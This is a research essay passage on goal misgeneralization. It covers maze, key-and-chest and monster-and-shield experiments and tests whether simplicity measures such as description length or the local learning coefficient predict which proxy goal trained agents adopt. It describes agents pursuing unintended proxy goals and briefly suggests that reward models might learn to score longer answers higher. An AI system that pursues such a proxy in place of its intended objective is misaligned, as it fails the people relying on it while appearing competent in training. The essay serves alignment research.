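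| Share of random levels | Extra regret of the corner policy, δG | Episodes before the switch, n* |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 34,000 |
| 1% | 0.0062 | 420,000 |
| 0% | 0 | never |

Actual training seems to be slower. In Elliott and colleagues' main example, a run with 60% random levels, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates. Each update uses a batch of levels, so with even three levels per batch, the run would have passed 4,600 episodes by then.

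Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for at least 1.5 million episodes, and with 1% random levels the agents were still going to the corner at the end. Any switch to pursuing the cheese would therefore also come later than the table suggests. But those mazes had walls, so fetching cheese from anywhere probably takes a more complex policy, and δλ may be much larger.

The table does help explain why regret-based training works. Regret-based training replays random levels more often, so they make up a larger share of the levels the agent trains on. This raises δG and makes the switch happen earlier. Training for longer should help too, as long as some levels separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the game with cheese on a dish. With 0.1% separating levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even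 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. This fits the formula, in which a tenfold smaller share takes slightly more than ten times as long.

The theory therefore predicts the general direction correctly in several cases and incorrectly in one. Elliott and colleagues claim only a qualitative match with real training, because how their idealised learner relates to gradient descent is still an open question. The idealised learner can move to a better region as soon as the totals change, but gradient training has to find a path there, which may take a long time.

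### Which policy is simpler at an exact tie?

By the LLCs in the table, the corner policy is much simpler than the cheese policy, 126 against 329. Elliott and colleagues measured those values with 60% random levels, and the LLC depends on which levels count towards regret, so the values don't establish that the formula explains why agents trained only with the cheese in the corner go to the corner.

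At an exact tie, training uses only levels with the cheese in the corner. A parameter change that only ruins the mouse's response to cheese elsewhere doesn't lower performance on these levels, so more parameter settings near the cheese policy perform well. The policy's true LLC on corner levels alone therefore can't be higher than on the mixture, and it may be much lower. Much of the complexity behind the figure of 329 could come from skills the mouse doesn't need when the cheese is in the corner.

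The researchers re-estimated the LLC of agents trained on a mixture of levels, this time using only corner levels, where the corner policy and the cheese policy both have zero regret. The estimate often still spiked, or began to rise or fall at a different rate, when an agent moved from one policy to the other. Something in the encoding had therefore changed even though the regret on corner levels had not. But the estimates varied far more within each stage and between seeds than before, too much to show which policy is simpler when both have equal regret.

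The theory therefore predicts that when two policies fit training equally well, the agent will learn the one with the lower LLC, but it doesn't specify which policy that is. We can't use the agents' behaviour to find out, because inferring from agents going to the corner that the corner policy is simpler would assume what we want to test.

Elliott and colleagues see goal misgeneralization as "arguably an example" of a simpler policy beating one with lower regret. Stopping their example run after 2,000 updates would have produced a mouse that heads for the corner. They suggest that a similar trade-off could affect systems trained on human preferences, where a reward model might learn to score longer answers higher because this is simpler than judging quality.

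The comparison with the earlier maze agents is loose, though. The mouse in the example run was losing more than a third of a point per level, and further training corrected it. A mouse trained only with the cheese in the corner loses nothing, so training creates no pressure to correct it.

### A short goal with a complex encoding

Ranking the policies by LLC gives a different order from ranking them by goal length. In the 4-bit language, "reach cheese" takes 8 bits and "reach top left corner" takes 16, not counting the part about passing through the cheese. The policy with the shortest goal has the highest LLC, and the agents learned it last.

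The policy of moving up or left at random has the lowest LLC, but it hardly has a goal. The network can output the same two probabilities for every picture. The CoinRun actor that always moved right similarly followed a short rule for action that worked well enough for a while.

The estimates also change when the goal doesn't. In the final stage, the mouse went straight to the cheese, its policy hardly changed, and the goal description "Reach cheese" stayed 8 bits long, yet the LLC gradually fell in every run. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent settling on simpler ways of encoding the same policy.

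The LLC is defined in terms of volume, but it is also connected to description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) proves that the LLC helps determine the length of a two-part code, in which one part describes a model and the other uses the model to describe the data. The parameters of a network with a lower LLC have more freedom to vary, so they can be stored less precisely. The code describes the model as a whole and has no separate entry for a goal.

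The LLC is hard to use for forecasting because researchers estimate it from a network they have already trained. They could train one agent to seek the corner and another to seek the cheese, then compare their LLCs on corner levels to predict which goal a third agent would pursue if both goals fit its training equally well. To make this prediction before training the third agent, they would need much less noisy LLC estimates on corner levels.

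### Simplicity bias in other networks

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers have spent years studying simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions. Most of this work uses supervised learning, in which every training example comes with its correct answer.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a trade-off much like the one between regret and the LLC. Their idealised learner minimises

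L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe a model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions cost. If one model takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice after 20,000 examples. If both predict equally well, the shorter model stays ahead however much data arrives.

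To test this, Marty and colleagues made pictures of handwritten digits and had networks classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer. Its colour was often a guide too, simpler to use but usually less reliable. They report that the networks switched between features in the order the compression theory predicts.

The pictures also carried small watermarks, from which a network could predict the answer very well, but only by memorising many patterns. Here the bias towards simplicity helps by keeping the network from relying on the watermarks. According to the theory, a network with enough data will use them anyway and may fail when they change. More training therefore leads to the intended feature only if no other feature predicts the answers better.

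This is some of the clearest evidence that a length measured in advance can predict what a network learns. But that length depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues estimate it by prequential coding, which adds up a model's prediction loss on each new batch of data after training on the earlier ones, so a function that a network learns quickly has a short code. The result therefore doesn't separate simplicity from speed of learning, the rival explanation that the commenter on StefanHex and Julian_R's post called kinetics. It also doesn't mean that a network will favor a feature with a short name in English.

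Other studies measure simplicity differently. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists several measures, including how straight the boundary between two classes is and how much a network's output varies along a path between two inputs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the degree of a polynomial fitted to the network's behaviour, and treats the idea that simplicity underlies good generalisation as a conjecture. These measures all apply to a function from inputs to outputs. In the maze, that function is the whole policy, so none of them would give a length for "reach cheese" on its own.

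The strength of the bias also depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on findings that trace the bias to ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They searched for activation functions better suited to particular tasks. On image tasks, the best ones were almost identical to ReLU and a close relative. On other tasks, including some where networks tend to learn shortcuts, functions that favour more complex solutions did better.

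Elliott and colleagues used a network with ReLU activations. If Teney and colleagues are right about where simplicity bias comes from, changing the activation function could change which policy an agent learns when two fit training equally well, even if the levels, the reward and the wording of both goals stay the same. Retraining the corner agents with a different activation function would test whether their preference for the corner comes from simplicity bias.

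## Maze with a yellow line: colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which both rival goals are objects. They replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line on a random square and trained a mouse to reach it. They then tested the mouse in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line but no yellow line, so it had to choose between the colour of its old target and the shape.

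The mouse went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. In the group's 2021 write-up, the mouse was instead trained on a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it favoured colour over shape in both versions.

The case suits the question because the two goals are about equally short in English. In the 4-bit language, "reach yellow" and "reach line" each take 8 bits, which gives them even odds. Adding a planner doesn't separate them, because the target could be on any square in training and both goals need the same general route-finder. Assuming that the agent will pursue the proxy doesn't help either, because the reward was for reaching something that was both yellow and a line, which doesn't settle which goal is the proxy. Langosco and colleagues call the result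 goal misgeneralization only if the mouse was meant to collect lines. Ranking the goals by length predicts no firm preference, but the mouse seemed to have one.

### Lines that disappeared

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and found that the line and the gem were sometimes missing from the images the network received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network, which can make a thin line vanish in the largest mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

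A mouse with no preference would still reach the gem first in about 65% of levels if it headed for whichever object it could see, and reached either one first equally often when it could see both or neither. This is because the gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, so the share of levels with only the gem visible is 30 percentage points higher than the share with only the line visible. The real mouse reached the gem first in 89% of levels, so it probably did prefer the gem, but by less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

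Even when visible, the objects often covered only one to four pixels, which leaves little shape to recognise. The line must also have disappeared in many training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest the mouse may have learned a search habit, such as following the left wall, that finds targets it can't see.

### A thousand agents in a small maze

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the line and the gem in matching pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking, and they made both objects end the episode. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them over more than 10 million episodes.

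The researchers measured capability and preference separately. They measured capability by the average number of steps the mouse took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the mouse reached a given object first. Because a mouse can step on one object by accident on its way to the other, they also tested an agent in a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

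Without the first measure, a score of 50% could come from either a competent mouse with no preference between the two objects or a mouse that wanders until it bumps into one of them.

They first trained 100 agents, differing only in random seed, to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels. When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several were just as competent but had no preference.

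The researchers then changed the line from red to green. The agents mostly stayed competent, but many of them now preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this shift, since green is no closer to yellow than red is. When the line was blue, some agents lost their competence.

### Three grids instead of one picture

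The network receives each image as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. These grids are called channels. The pure colours in the experiment have the following values:

| Colour | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a black background, a yellow line appears identically in the red and green channels and is missing from the blue one. A mouse can find it using either of the first two, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that each agent's preferences depend mainly on which channel it happened to learn from. The consequences for the tests are as follows:

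| Objects in the test | Mouse that uses the red channel | Mouse that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line, yellow gem | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green line, yellow gem | Only the gem visible | Both visible |
| Red line, green line | Only the red line visible | Only the green line visible |

On this account, a mouse that picks the yellow gem over the red line may be using the green channel, where the red line doesn't show up, rather than pursuing yellow things.

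The game's background textures complicate this because they are not spread evenly across the three colour channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected this was why the red and green lines had given such different results. They trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more similar. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

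If the account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both choices come from relying on the green channel. The two preferences were correlated, though less strongly than the researchers had expected (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it had learned the line's shape and also preferred green, but less strongly than it preferred lines.

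Shape probably matters for more agents than that one. The green line and the yellow gem both have a green value of 255, so an agent that only measured brightness in the green channel would have no reason to prefer either. The many agents that preferred the green line must have used something else, either the line's shape or the red in the gem. "Looks for a line in the green channel" would fit them better than "looks for green". Such an agent would detect objects through the green channel and use shape to help choose among them.

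Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. They then offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are at full strength in the red channel, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. Instead, about half the agents pursued the line and half pursued the gem, which the researchers couldn't explain.

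The agents' choices may partly reflect avoidance. When the same agents chose between a red line and a green or blue one, some reached the red line first more than 80% of the time, as if steering around the other line. The researchers suggest the agents may treat green and blue lines as walls. Because yellow contains green, an agent that avoids green would also avoid a yellow line and end up at the red gem.

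### The shortest description in channel values

The channel account suggests measuring description length in a language made of the network's inputs. A simple detector multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Suppose stating each weight or threshold takes 4 bits and naming a channel takes 2.

"High in the green channel" needs the name of the channel, one weight and one threshold, or 10 bits in all. "Yellow" needs a weight for every channel, because the detector has to reject red, green and white. With each channel rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule

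red + green − blue > 1.5

accepts yellow and rejects the other seven pure colours. It has three weights and a threshold, so it takes 16 bits. "Line" is longer still, because the detector has to compare neighbouring pixels. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in a single channel needs nine weights and a threshold, or 40 bits, and recognising lines in every colour would take more.

The rule about one channel is therefore shorter than a translation of either English goal, and its 6-bit lead over "yellow" gives odds of 64 to 1. The 4-bit price is arbitrary, but the order stays the same at any price above 1 bit per number. All three rules pick out the same object when the only thing to find is a yellow line on black. (On textured backgrounds the one-channel rule would sometimes respond to the background, so it would need some information about shape as well.)

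The length hypothesis seems to fit better when the goals are described in channel values instead of English. The English descriptions tie in length, so the hypothesis makes no prediction, but one channel description is clearly the shortest, and many agents behave roughly as if they had learned it. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek identified the channels from the agents' behaviour with green and blue lines. They also make no claim about description length and call the choice of channel arbitrary.

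Switching to channel values is easier to defend than rewording a goal until it comes out shorter. The numbers in the three channels are what the network receives, and someone could have chosen to use them before any test. Suppose somebody had. "High in red" and "high in green" are equally short, so they would have expected about half of the agents to learn each rule. This gives three predictions:

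- Given a red line and a green line, agents trained on a yellow line should split evenly. They did, roughly.
- Given a red line and a yellow gem, the half using the green channel should go to the gem and the other half should have no reason to prefer it. On textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the gem.
- Agents trained on a red line should all learn the same rule, and should then have no preference between a yellow line and a red gem. Instead, some pursued one and some the other.

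The first prediction is right, but it follows from symmetry as much as from description length. Yellow contains equal amounts of red and green, so almost any theory that treats the channels alike would predict an even split. The second prediction fails unless the forecaster also studies the background textures, and the third fails outright. Fitting the language to the inputs helps explain why the agents differ, but it doesn't produce a reliable forecast.

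The one-channel rule also may not be the simplest for a real network, which has a weight for every channel anyway. On a black background, a detector works whenever the sum of its red and green weights is large enough, so most working settings use both channels. This fits the finding that many agents have no strong preference between a red line and a green one. It also fits better with the idea that training finds larger regions of parameter space than with the idea that it finds the rule with the fewest terms.

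A direct test would change how the images encode colour while keeping the mazes and the English descriptions of the goals the same. The images could encode colour as hue, saturation and brightness, so that a single number, the hue, separates yellow from both red and green. If agents learn rules that are short in terms of their inputs, agents trained on these images should pursue yellow more consistently.

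### Lengths measured with networks

Researchers have ranked colour and shape for image classifiers without inventing a language to describe them. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the right label perfectly, then tested them on pictures where these features predicted different labels. All three kinds of network, each trained from ten random starting points, relied on colour far more than on the other features.

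The complexity of each feature was measured by the size of the smallest network that could learn to label pictures by that feature with less than 1% error on its training set. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters did not reach that error rate for orientation. This order matched the feature preferences of one of the three kinds of network. The other two used colour almost exclusively.

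They also ran an experiment much like the one StefanHex and Julian_R later proposed. They took networks that had learned to use a particular feature, disturbed their parameters, and retrained them on pictures where all features agreed. Networks that had used colour kept using it even after large disturbances, while those that had used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the disturbance grew. This supports the idea that simpler solutions take up more of parameter space, at least in classifiers.

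In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how well a simple readout could recover colour, shape and texture from the upper layers of untrained networks. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks mostly represented the one that had been easier to recover before training.

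Either study would have led a forecaster to expect the agent to pursue colour over shape in the maze, and Hermann and Lampinen's appeared before the maze experiment. This prediction is better than any based on English descriptions of the goals, and it was correct for the yellow gem and the red line. It doesn't help with the green line, though, because it treats colour as a single feature.

It also fails for Brown and Young's maze agents. They generally went by shape more than colour, though the balance depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature. A forecaster would have to measure how hard it is for the particular network to detect each feature against the background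 it will appear on.

### What seeds mean for the prediction

A rule that names one goal for each training set can be right only about the agents that pursue that goal. When agents trained on a yellow line choose between a red line and a green one, any such rule is wrong about roughly half of them. A better measure of length can't fix this, because the agents were trained the same way, have the same candidate goals, and differ only in their random seeds. Friedl and colleagues assume in their proof that training may output any agent that is optimal in training, and in this maze it does output several kinds.

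A simplicity prior can account for this if its odds apply across seeds. Descriptions of equal length would then give an even split between the two goals, and a description 3 bits shorter would give its goal about 89 agents in 100. A single agent is compatible with both splits, so telling them apart takes many agents. If the true split is even, a batch of 100 will nearly always contain between 40 and 60 of each kind, far from 89.

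Agreement between seeds can also be misleading. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds in their experiments, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found similar consistency in their first test, where most of the 100 agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. But many of the same agents differed from one another when tested with the green line. Someone who had tested only the red line would have concluded that this training method reliably produces agents that follow colour.

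An average over seeds can hide such disagreements between agents, as in CoinRun, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek plot each agent as a separate point. In the test with red and green lines, some agents clearly preferred one line and others had no clear preference. A forecast of the share of agents that will pursue each goal would therefore leave out the agents with no clear preference.

To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. One agent stayed highly competent and had no colour preference in any test. Another did worse than random movement when both lines used only one channel. A third was the only agent to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent.

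The researchers found these agents by searching thousands of measurements, so some odd results were bound to turn up. But each measurement covers 1,000 levels, so a strong preference is very unlikely to be a fluke of the test. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the largest AI models could also have such outliers, but consider it infeasible to retrain those models often enough to find out.

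## Keys and chests, and shields and apples

In CoinRun and the mazes, the agent only had to reach one object. In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a game in which an agent has to collect keys before it can open chests, and Langosco and colleagues later built it. The game takes place in a maze, where the agent picks up any key it walks onto. If it walks onto a chest while holding any key, it opens the chest and loses the key. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests.

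Barnett planned to train the agent in mazes with few keys and many chests. He hoped it would learn the simple goal of collecting as many keys as possible, since it would nearly always run into a chest on its way to the next key. He would then test it in a much larger maze with many keys and few chests. If the agent navigated well and gathered plenty of keys but opened few or no chests, it would still be competent but would be pursuing the wrong goal.

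Even an agent that opens chests perfectly collects some keys, so seeing the agent collect keys doesn't show which goal it learned. Barnett therefore suggested programming two agents by hand, one to collect keys and one to open chests, each as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaved more like the key-collector, it would probably have learned the proxy goal of collecting keys.

Unlike the explanations of CoinRun, this forecast came before the experiment, and it predicted a simple goal. But Barnett designed the levels to make the agent likely to learn that goal, so anyone who always predicts the proxy would have made the same forecast.

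### What the agent did with spare keys

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half of the keys. The detours brought no reward and delayed opening the chests, which lowered the discounted reward.

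The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right of the picture. This wouldn't help it open chests or collect more keys, since it already had the keys shown there. The agent seems to have been drawn to anything that looked like a key. In training, it could usually spend a key soon after finding it, so it presumably had little practice with a full inventory on display.

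Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They give less evidence for this than for their CoinRun result. They don't report how many keys the agent collected or how often it got stuck on the display, and they didn't compare it with hand-programmed agents. Their only graph of results for this game shows a much lower average reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes.

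### Why the tie is only approximate

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt this game too, with a mouse and the same grid size as in Cheese in the Corner. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. A level ended once the mouse had opened all the chests or used all the keys, or after 128 moves.

The goal "collect keys" doesn't fit these training levels by itself. A mouse that pursues only keys may open chests by walking over them, but it can open at most two before it picks up the third and last key. It then has no reason to go anywhere, so it gets at most two-thirds of the available reward unless it wanders onto another chest. Barnett's plan avoided this problem by ending each training episode before the agent ran out of keys.

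Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use a proxy goal that rewards both objects. It could, for example, give 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1. When η is small, the mouse should make long detours for keys. As η approaches 1, the proxy turns into the intended goal.

In a training level, a mouse pursuing either goal collects all three keys and opens three chests, but the order can differ. Suppose one mouse alternates between keys and chests, opening chests on moves 10, 20 and 30. Another collects all three keys first and opens chests on moves 20, 25 and 30. With the discount of 0.999 per move that the researchers used, their returns are

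0.999^9 + 0.999^19 + 0.999^29 ≈ 2.944

0.999^19 + 0.999^24 + 0.999^29 ≈ 2.929

Collecting the keys first reduces this mouse's reward by only 0.5%. In some layouts it is even better, because a short detour for a second key can let the mouse reach the later chests sooner.

In a test level, seven of the ten keys are useless. Even so, a 60-move detour before the first chest reduces the reward by only about 6% through discounting. The mouse loses much more if it uses up its 128 moves before opening all the chests.

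With ordinary training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until levels with 10 keys and 3 chests made up about 10% of the training mix. To check that low reward in the test levels came from pursuing the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tracked how many keys the mouse was carrying, since it can never use more than three. Agents that earned less reward tended to carry more keys. Regret-based training needed fewer of the 10-key levels when it used each level's exact best score, but one version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score.

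A commenter on Barnett's proposal had expected the experiment to work better if the agent could see only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it. An agent that saw the whole maze, the commenter reasoned, could more easily discover the policy of going to the nearest key and then the nearest chest. The mouse in this version sees the whole maze, and it still learned to over-collect.

### The shorter goal made the wrong prediction

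Keys and chests is informative because the proxy has the longer description. In the 4-bit language, "open chests" takes 8 bits and "collect keys and open chests" takes 20. If the same competent planner serves both goals, "open chests" needs no mention of keys, because the planner fetches keys when it needs them. The 12-bit difference gives odds of 4,096 to 1 in favour of the intended goal, but the agents over-collected keys.

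Both parts of the longer goal are necessary here, unlike the extra condition in CoinRun's "get the coin and reach the end". The goal doesn't fit the training levels without the part about chests, and the part about keys is needed to explain why the agents collected spare keys.

A forecaster could avoid the wrong prediction by choosing different words. "Collect everything" covers both objects in 8 bits, which gives it even odds against "open chests". Description length would then favor neither goal, so the forecaster would still have no reason to expect the proxy.

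### A condition that never failed in training

The ranking changes if we describe the agent by a rule for action. To avoid waste, an agent should collect another key only while it holds fewer keys than there are chests left, which is a longer rule than "always collect keys". The rule "collect keys only while chests remain" isn't enough, because an agent following it still picks up every spare key as long as one chest is unopened, much as Langosco's agent did.

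That rule requires counting two things and comparing the counts. In a training level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the mouse never holds more than 3 keys, and at least 7 chests are always left. The condition is therefore always true in these levels, and dropping it doesn't change what the mouse does there. This means the rules with and without the condition are exactly tied in these levels, while the two goals are only approximately tied.

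We can compare three accounts of the agent in the made-up language. All three also need a way to find routes through the maze, which the lengths below leave out:

| Account | Bits | Spare keys in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: "open chests". Planner: "try every order of keys and chests, add up the routes, take the best" | 64 | Leaves them |
| Rule: "fetch the nearest key, open any chest close by" | 36 | Collects them |
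| The same rule, plus "unless you hold enough for the chests left" | 68 | Leaves them |

The rule without the condition is the shortest of the three accounts and the only one that matches the agents' behaviour. It is shorter than the rule with the condition whatever the vocabulary, because the longer rule contains it. But if the language had a single word for the planner, the goal with a planner would take 12 bits and be the shortest.

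Some evidence suggests that training didn't produce a general planner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained some agents only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. These agents did well on those levels but not on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests. A planner that could open chests efficiently in any maze should do well on both, so the agents seem to have learned habits that suited the levels they had seen.

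Planning also takes much more computation than its short description suggests. The researchers' program checks 21,600 orders of collection to calculate the best possible score for a level. There are 6 ways to order three keys, 720 ways to choose and order three chests out of ten, and 5 ways to interleave them so that each chest comes after a key for it. Description length measures the bits in the instructions, not the work of following them. A network has to choose each move in a single pass, so it can't check every order this way. Encoding even an approximate planner may take far more parameters than encoding an attraction to keys, though nobody has measured either for this game.

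### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues built a game with a similar structure. A 14-by-14 grid starts with 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time a monster reaches it while it has no shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to 10 shields but earns no points for picking them up.

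The monsters chase the agent, and each turn they have a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent can't outrun them for long. In one example, the agent loses four points in three steps before it picks up a shield and destroys a monster. One shield can be worth several apples, because destroying a monster prevents all its later attacks. Once no monsters are left, shields are useless and the agent should collect only apples.

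The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained only on short episodes had little experience of a grid without monsters. In the test, however, they often destroyed all the monsters. The difference between training and testing therefore came partly from the agents' own success, whereas in keys and chests the experimenters changed the numbers of objects.

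Agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. With no monsters around, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of an agent that moves at random, so they were no longer seeking shields.

Too little training doesn't explain the difference. Shah and colleagues trained each agent for at least 3 billion steps, by which point performance had levelled off. The agents trained on 100-step episodes also show that this kind of network can learn to stop collecting shields when its training includes enough time without monsters.

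For each episode length, the researchers trained ten seeds, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged 100 test episodes for each of the other eight. This gives a stable average but removes the kind of outlier that Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for. In the discussion of the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, one of the researchers recalled that they had wanted this mechanism from the beginning and had to play around with the game. The experiment is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but not of how often it would happen in games nobody had adjusted.

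The short-episode agents also didn't simply follow the shortest rule. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit training. At one end, an agent prefers shields to apples only when monsters are present, and at the other, it always prefers shields. The short-episode agents fell in between, collecting more shields than agents trained on long episodes but fewer than they would have if they always preferred shields.

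The agents may have learned to fetch a shield whenever they held only a few. Monsters keep using up shields in training, so this rule would work well there. With no monsters left, an agent following it would collect shields until it had more than a few, then turn to apples. Plotting how many shields the agents picked up against how many they already held would test this. Plotting each agent separately would also help, because an intermediate average could come from a mixture of agents that mostly collect shields and agents that mostly collect apples.

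### Does "collect apples" fail in training?

StefanHex and Julian_R used this game as an example of agents picking simple goals. They listed five candidates: collect apples, collect shields, collect shields and apples, collect apples but also shields while monsters exist, and collect exactly five shields and then apples. They ruled out the first two because an agent pursuing either would do badly in training. Of the other three, "collect shields and apples" is the shortest, and they judged that the agent had adopted something like it.

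They rule out "collect apples", arguing that a monster would eat the agent. But if monsters did kill the agent, a competent planner would fetch shields to survive and eat more apples, just as a planner that opens chests fetches keys. "Collect apples" would then work in training, and it would be the shortest description on the list. It would fail only for an agent that doesn't plan and walks to the nearest apple even when a monster is chasing it.

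Under the rules Shah and colleagues give, however, an agent attacked by a monster loses a point and carries on. A planner whose only goal was apples would have little reason to avoid attacks, and the lost points could easily outweigh the apples. "Collect apples" therefore probably fails in training, even with a planner, because it leaves out attacks, which are half of what the reward measures.

In the monster game, the full intended goal, "eat apples and avoid monsters", takes 20 bits, and the proxy, "collect apples and shields", takes 16, so the prediction that the agent pursues the shorter goal is roughly right. But "maximise score" also describes the intended goal and takes 8 bits. Which goal is shorter depends on the wording, and reasonable people would word the intended goal differently, so the monster game can't be scored by goal length alone. The case against the prediction rests on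 keys and chests, where the reward has only one part.

The last two candidates on the list are also better described as plans than as separate goals. A good planner would collect shields while monsters exist in order to eat apples and avoid attacks. It could also collect exactly five shields, because five are enough to destroy five monsters. Writing these plans out as goals makes the intended goal look long, because its description then includes steps that a planner would work out. The comparison becomes one between the lengths of rules for action. On that measure the result resembles keys and chests, because "always collect shields" is shorter than "collect shields while monsters remain", and the condition was almost always true in training.

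### Keys as an earlier signal

Another reason the agent might have learned to collect keys, Langosco and colleagues suggest, is that the proxy is less sparse than the intended goal. In a level with three keys, the agent gets three rewards for opening chests, but would get six if the goal rewarded both keys and chests. The first reward would also come earlier, because the agent needs a key before it can open a chest.

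The actual training reward gives no points for keys, so it isn't obvious how this density could affect the agent. It might do so through the critic, because picking up a key can turn out better than the critic estimated even though it earns no reward.

A small model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a half-trained agent needs one key and one chest to earn 1 point. It has a probability p of finding a key and, once it has a key, a probability q of reaching a chest. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the expected reward is pq at the start, q once the agent has the key, and 1 when it opens the chest. The improvement at each step is

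- q(1 − p) for picking up the key
- 1 − q for opening the chest

When keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, p might be 0.3 and q might be 0.9. Picking up the key is then worth an improvement of 0.63 and opening the chest only 0.10, so most of the credit goes to the key. If we swap the probabilities, as in a maze with plenty of keys, picking up the key is worth 0.03 and opening the chest 0.70.

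On this account, the agent learns to go for keys because finding one was the hard part of training. As the agent improves, p rises towards 1 and the extra credit for keys shrinks, but training doesn't penalise the habit it has already formed. The researcher who recalled designing the monster game expected agents to keep collecting shields for a similar reason, saying that shields were "way more important during training".

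This explanation and the one based on short rules both fit the results, but we can tell them apart by moving the objects. Suppose every training level still has 3 keys and 10 chests, but the keys lie next to the agent's starting square and the chests are at the ends of long corridors. The condition about holding fewer keys than there are chests left is still always true, so the lengths of the two rules don't change. Agents should over-collect as much as before if they do it because the shorter rule leaves out that condition, but much less if they do it because keys earned most of the credit, since p is now high and q is low.

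### All the keys, then all the chests

A commenter on an online write-up of the experiment proposed describing the agent's goal differently, as collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests, and asked whether the agent goes on to open every chest when it isn't stuck on the inventory display.

Langosco and colleagues don't answer this directly, but two details of their paper count against a strict version of the commenter's reading. They write that the agent collects all the keys before opening any "remaining" chests, which suggests that it had already opened some. The low reward in the test mazes is also hard to explain if the agent always opened every chest in the end, because collecting spare keys first would delay its reward but wouldn't reduce the total unless it ran out of time. But the total could also be lower because the test mazes allowed fewer chests to be opened, and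 the paper doesn't give the numbers of objects needed to check.

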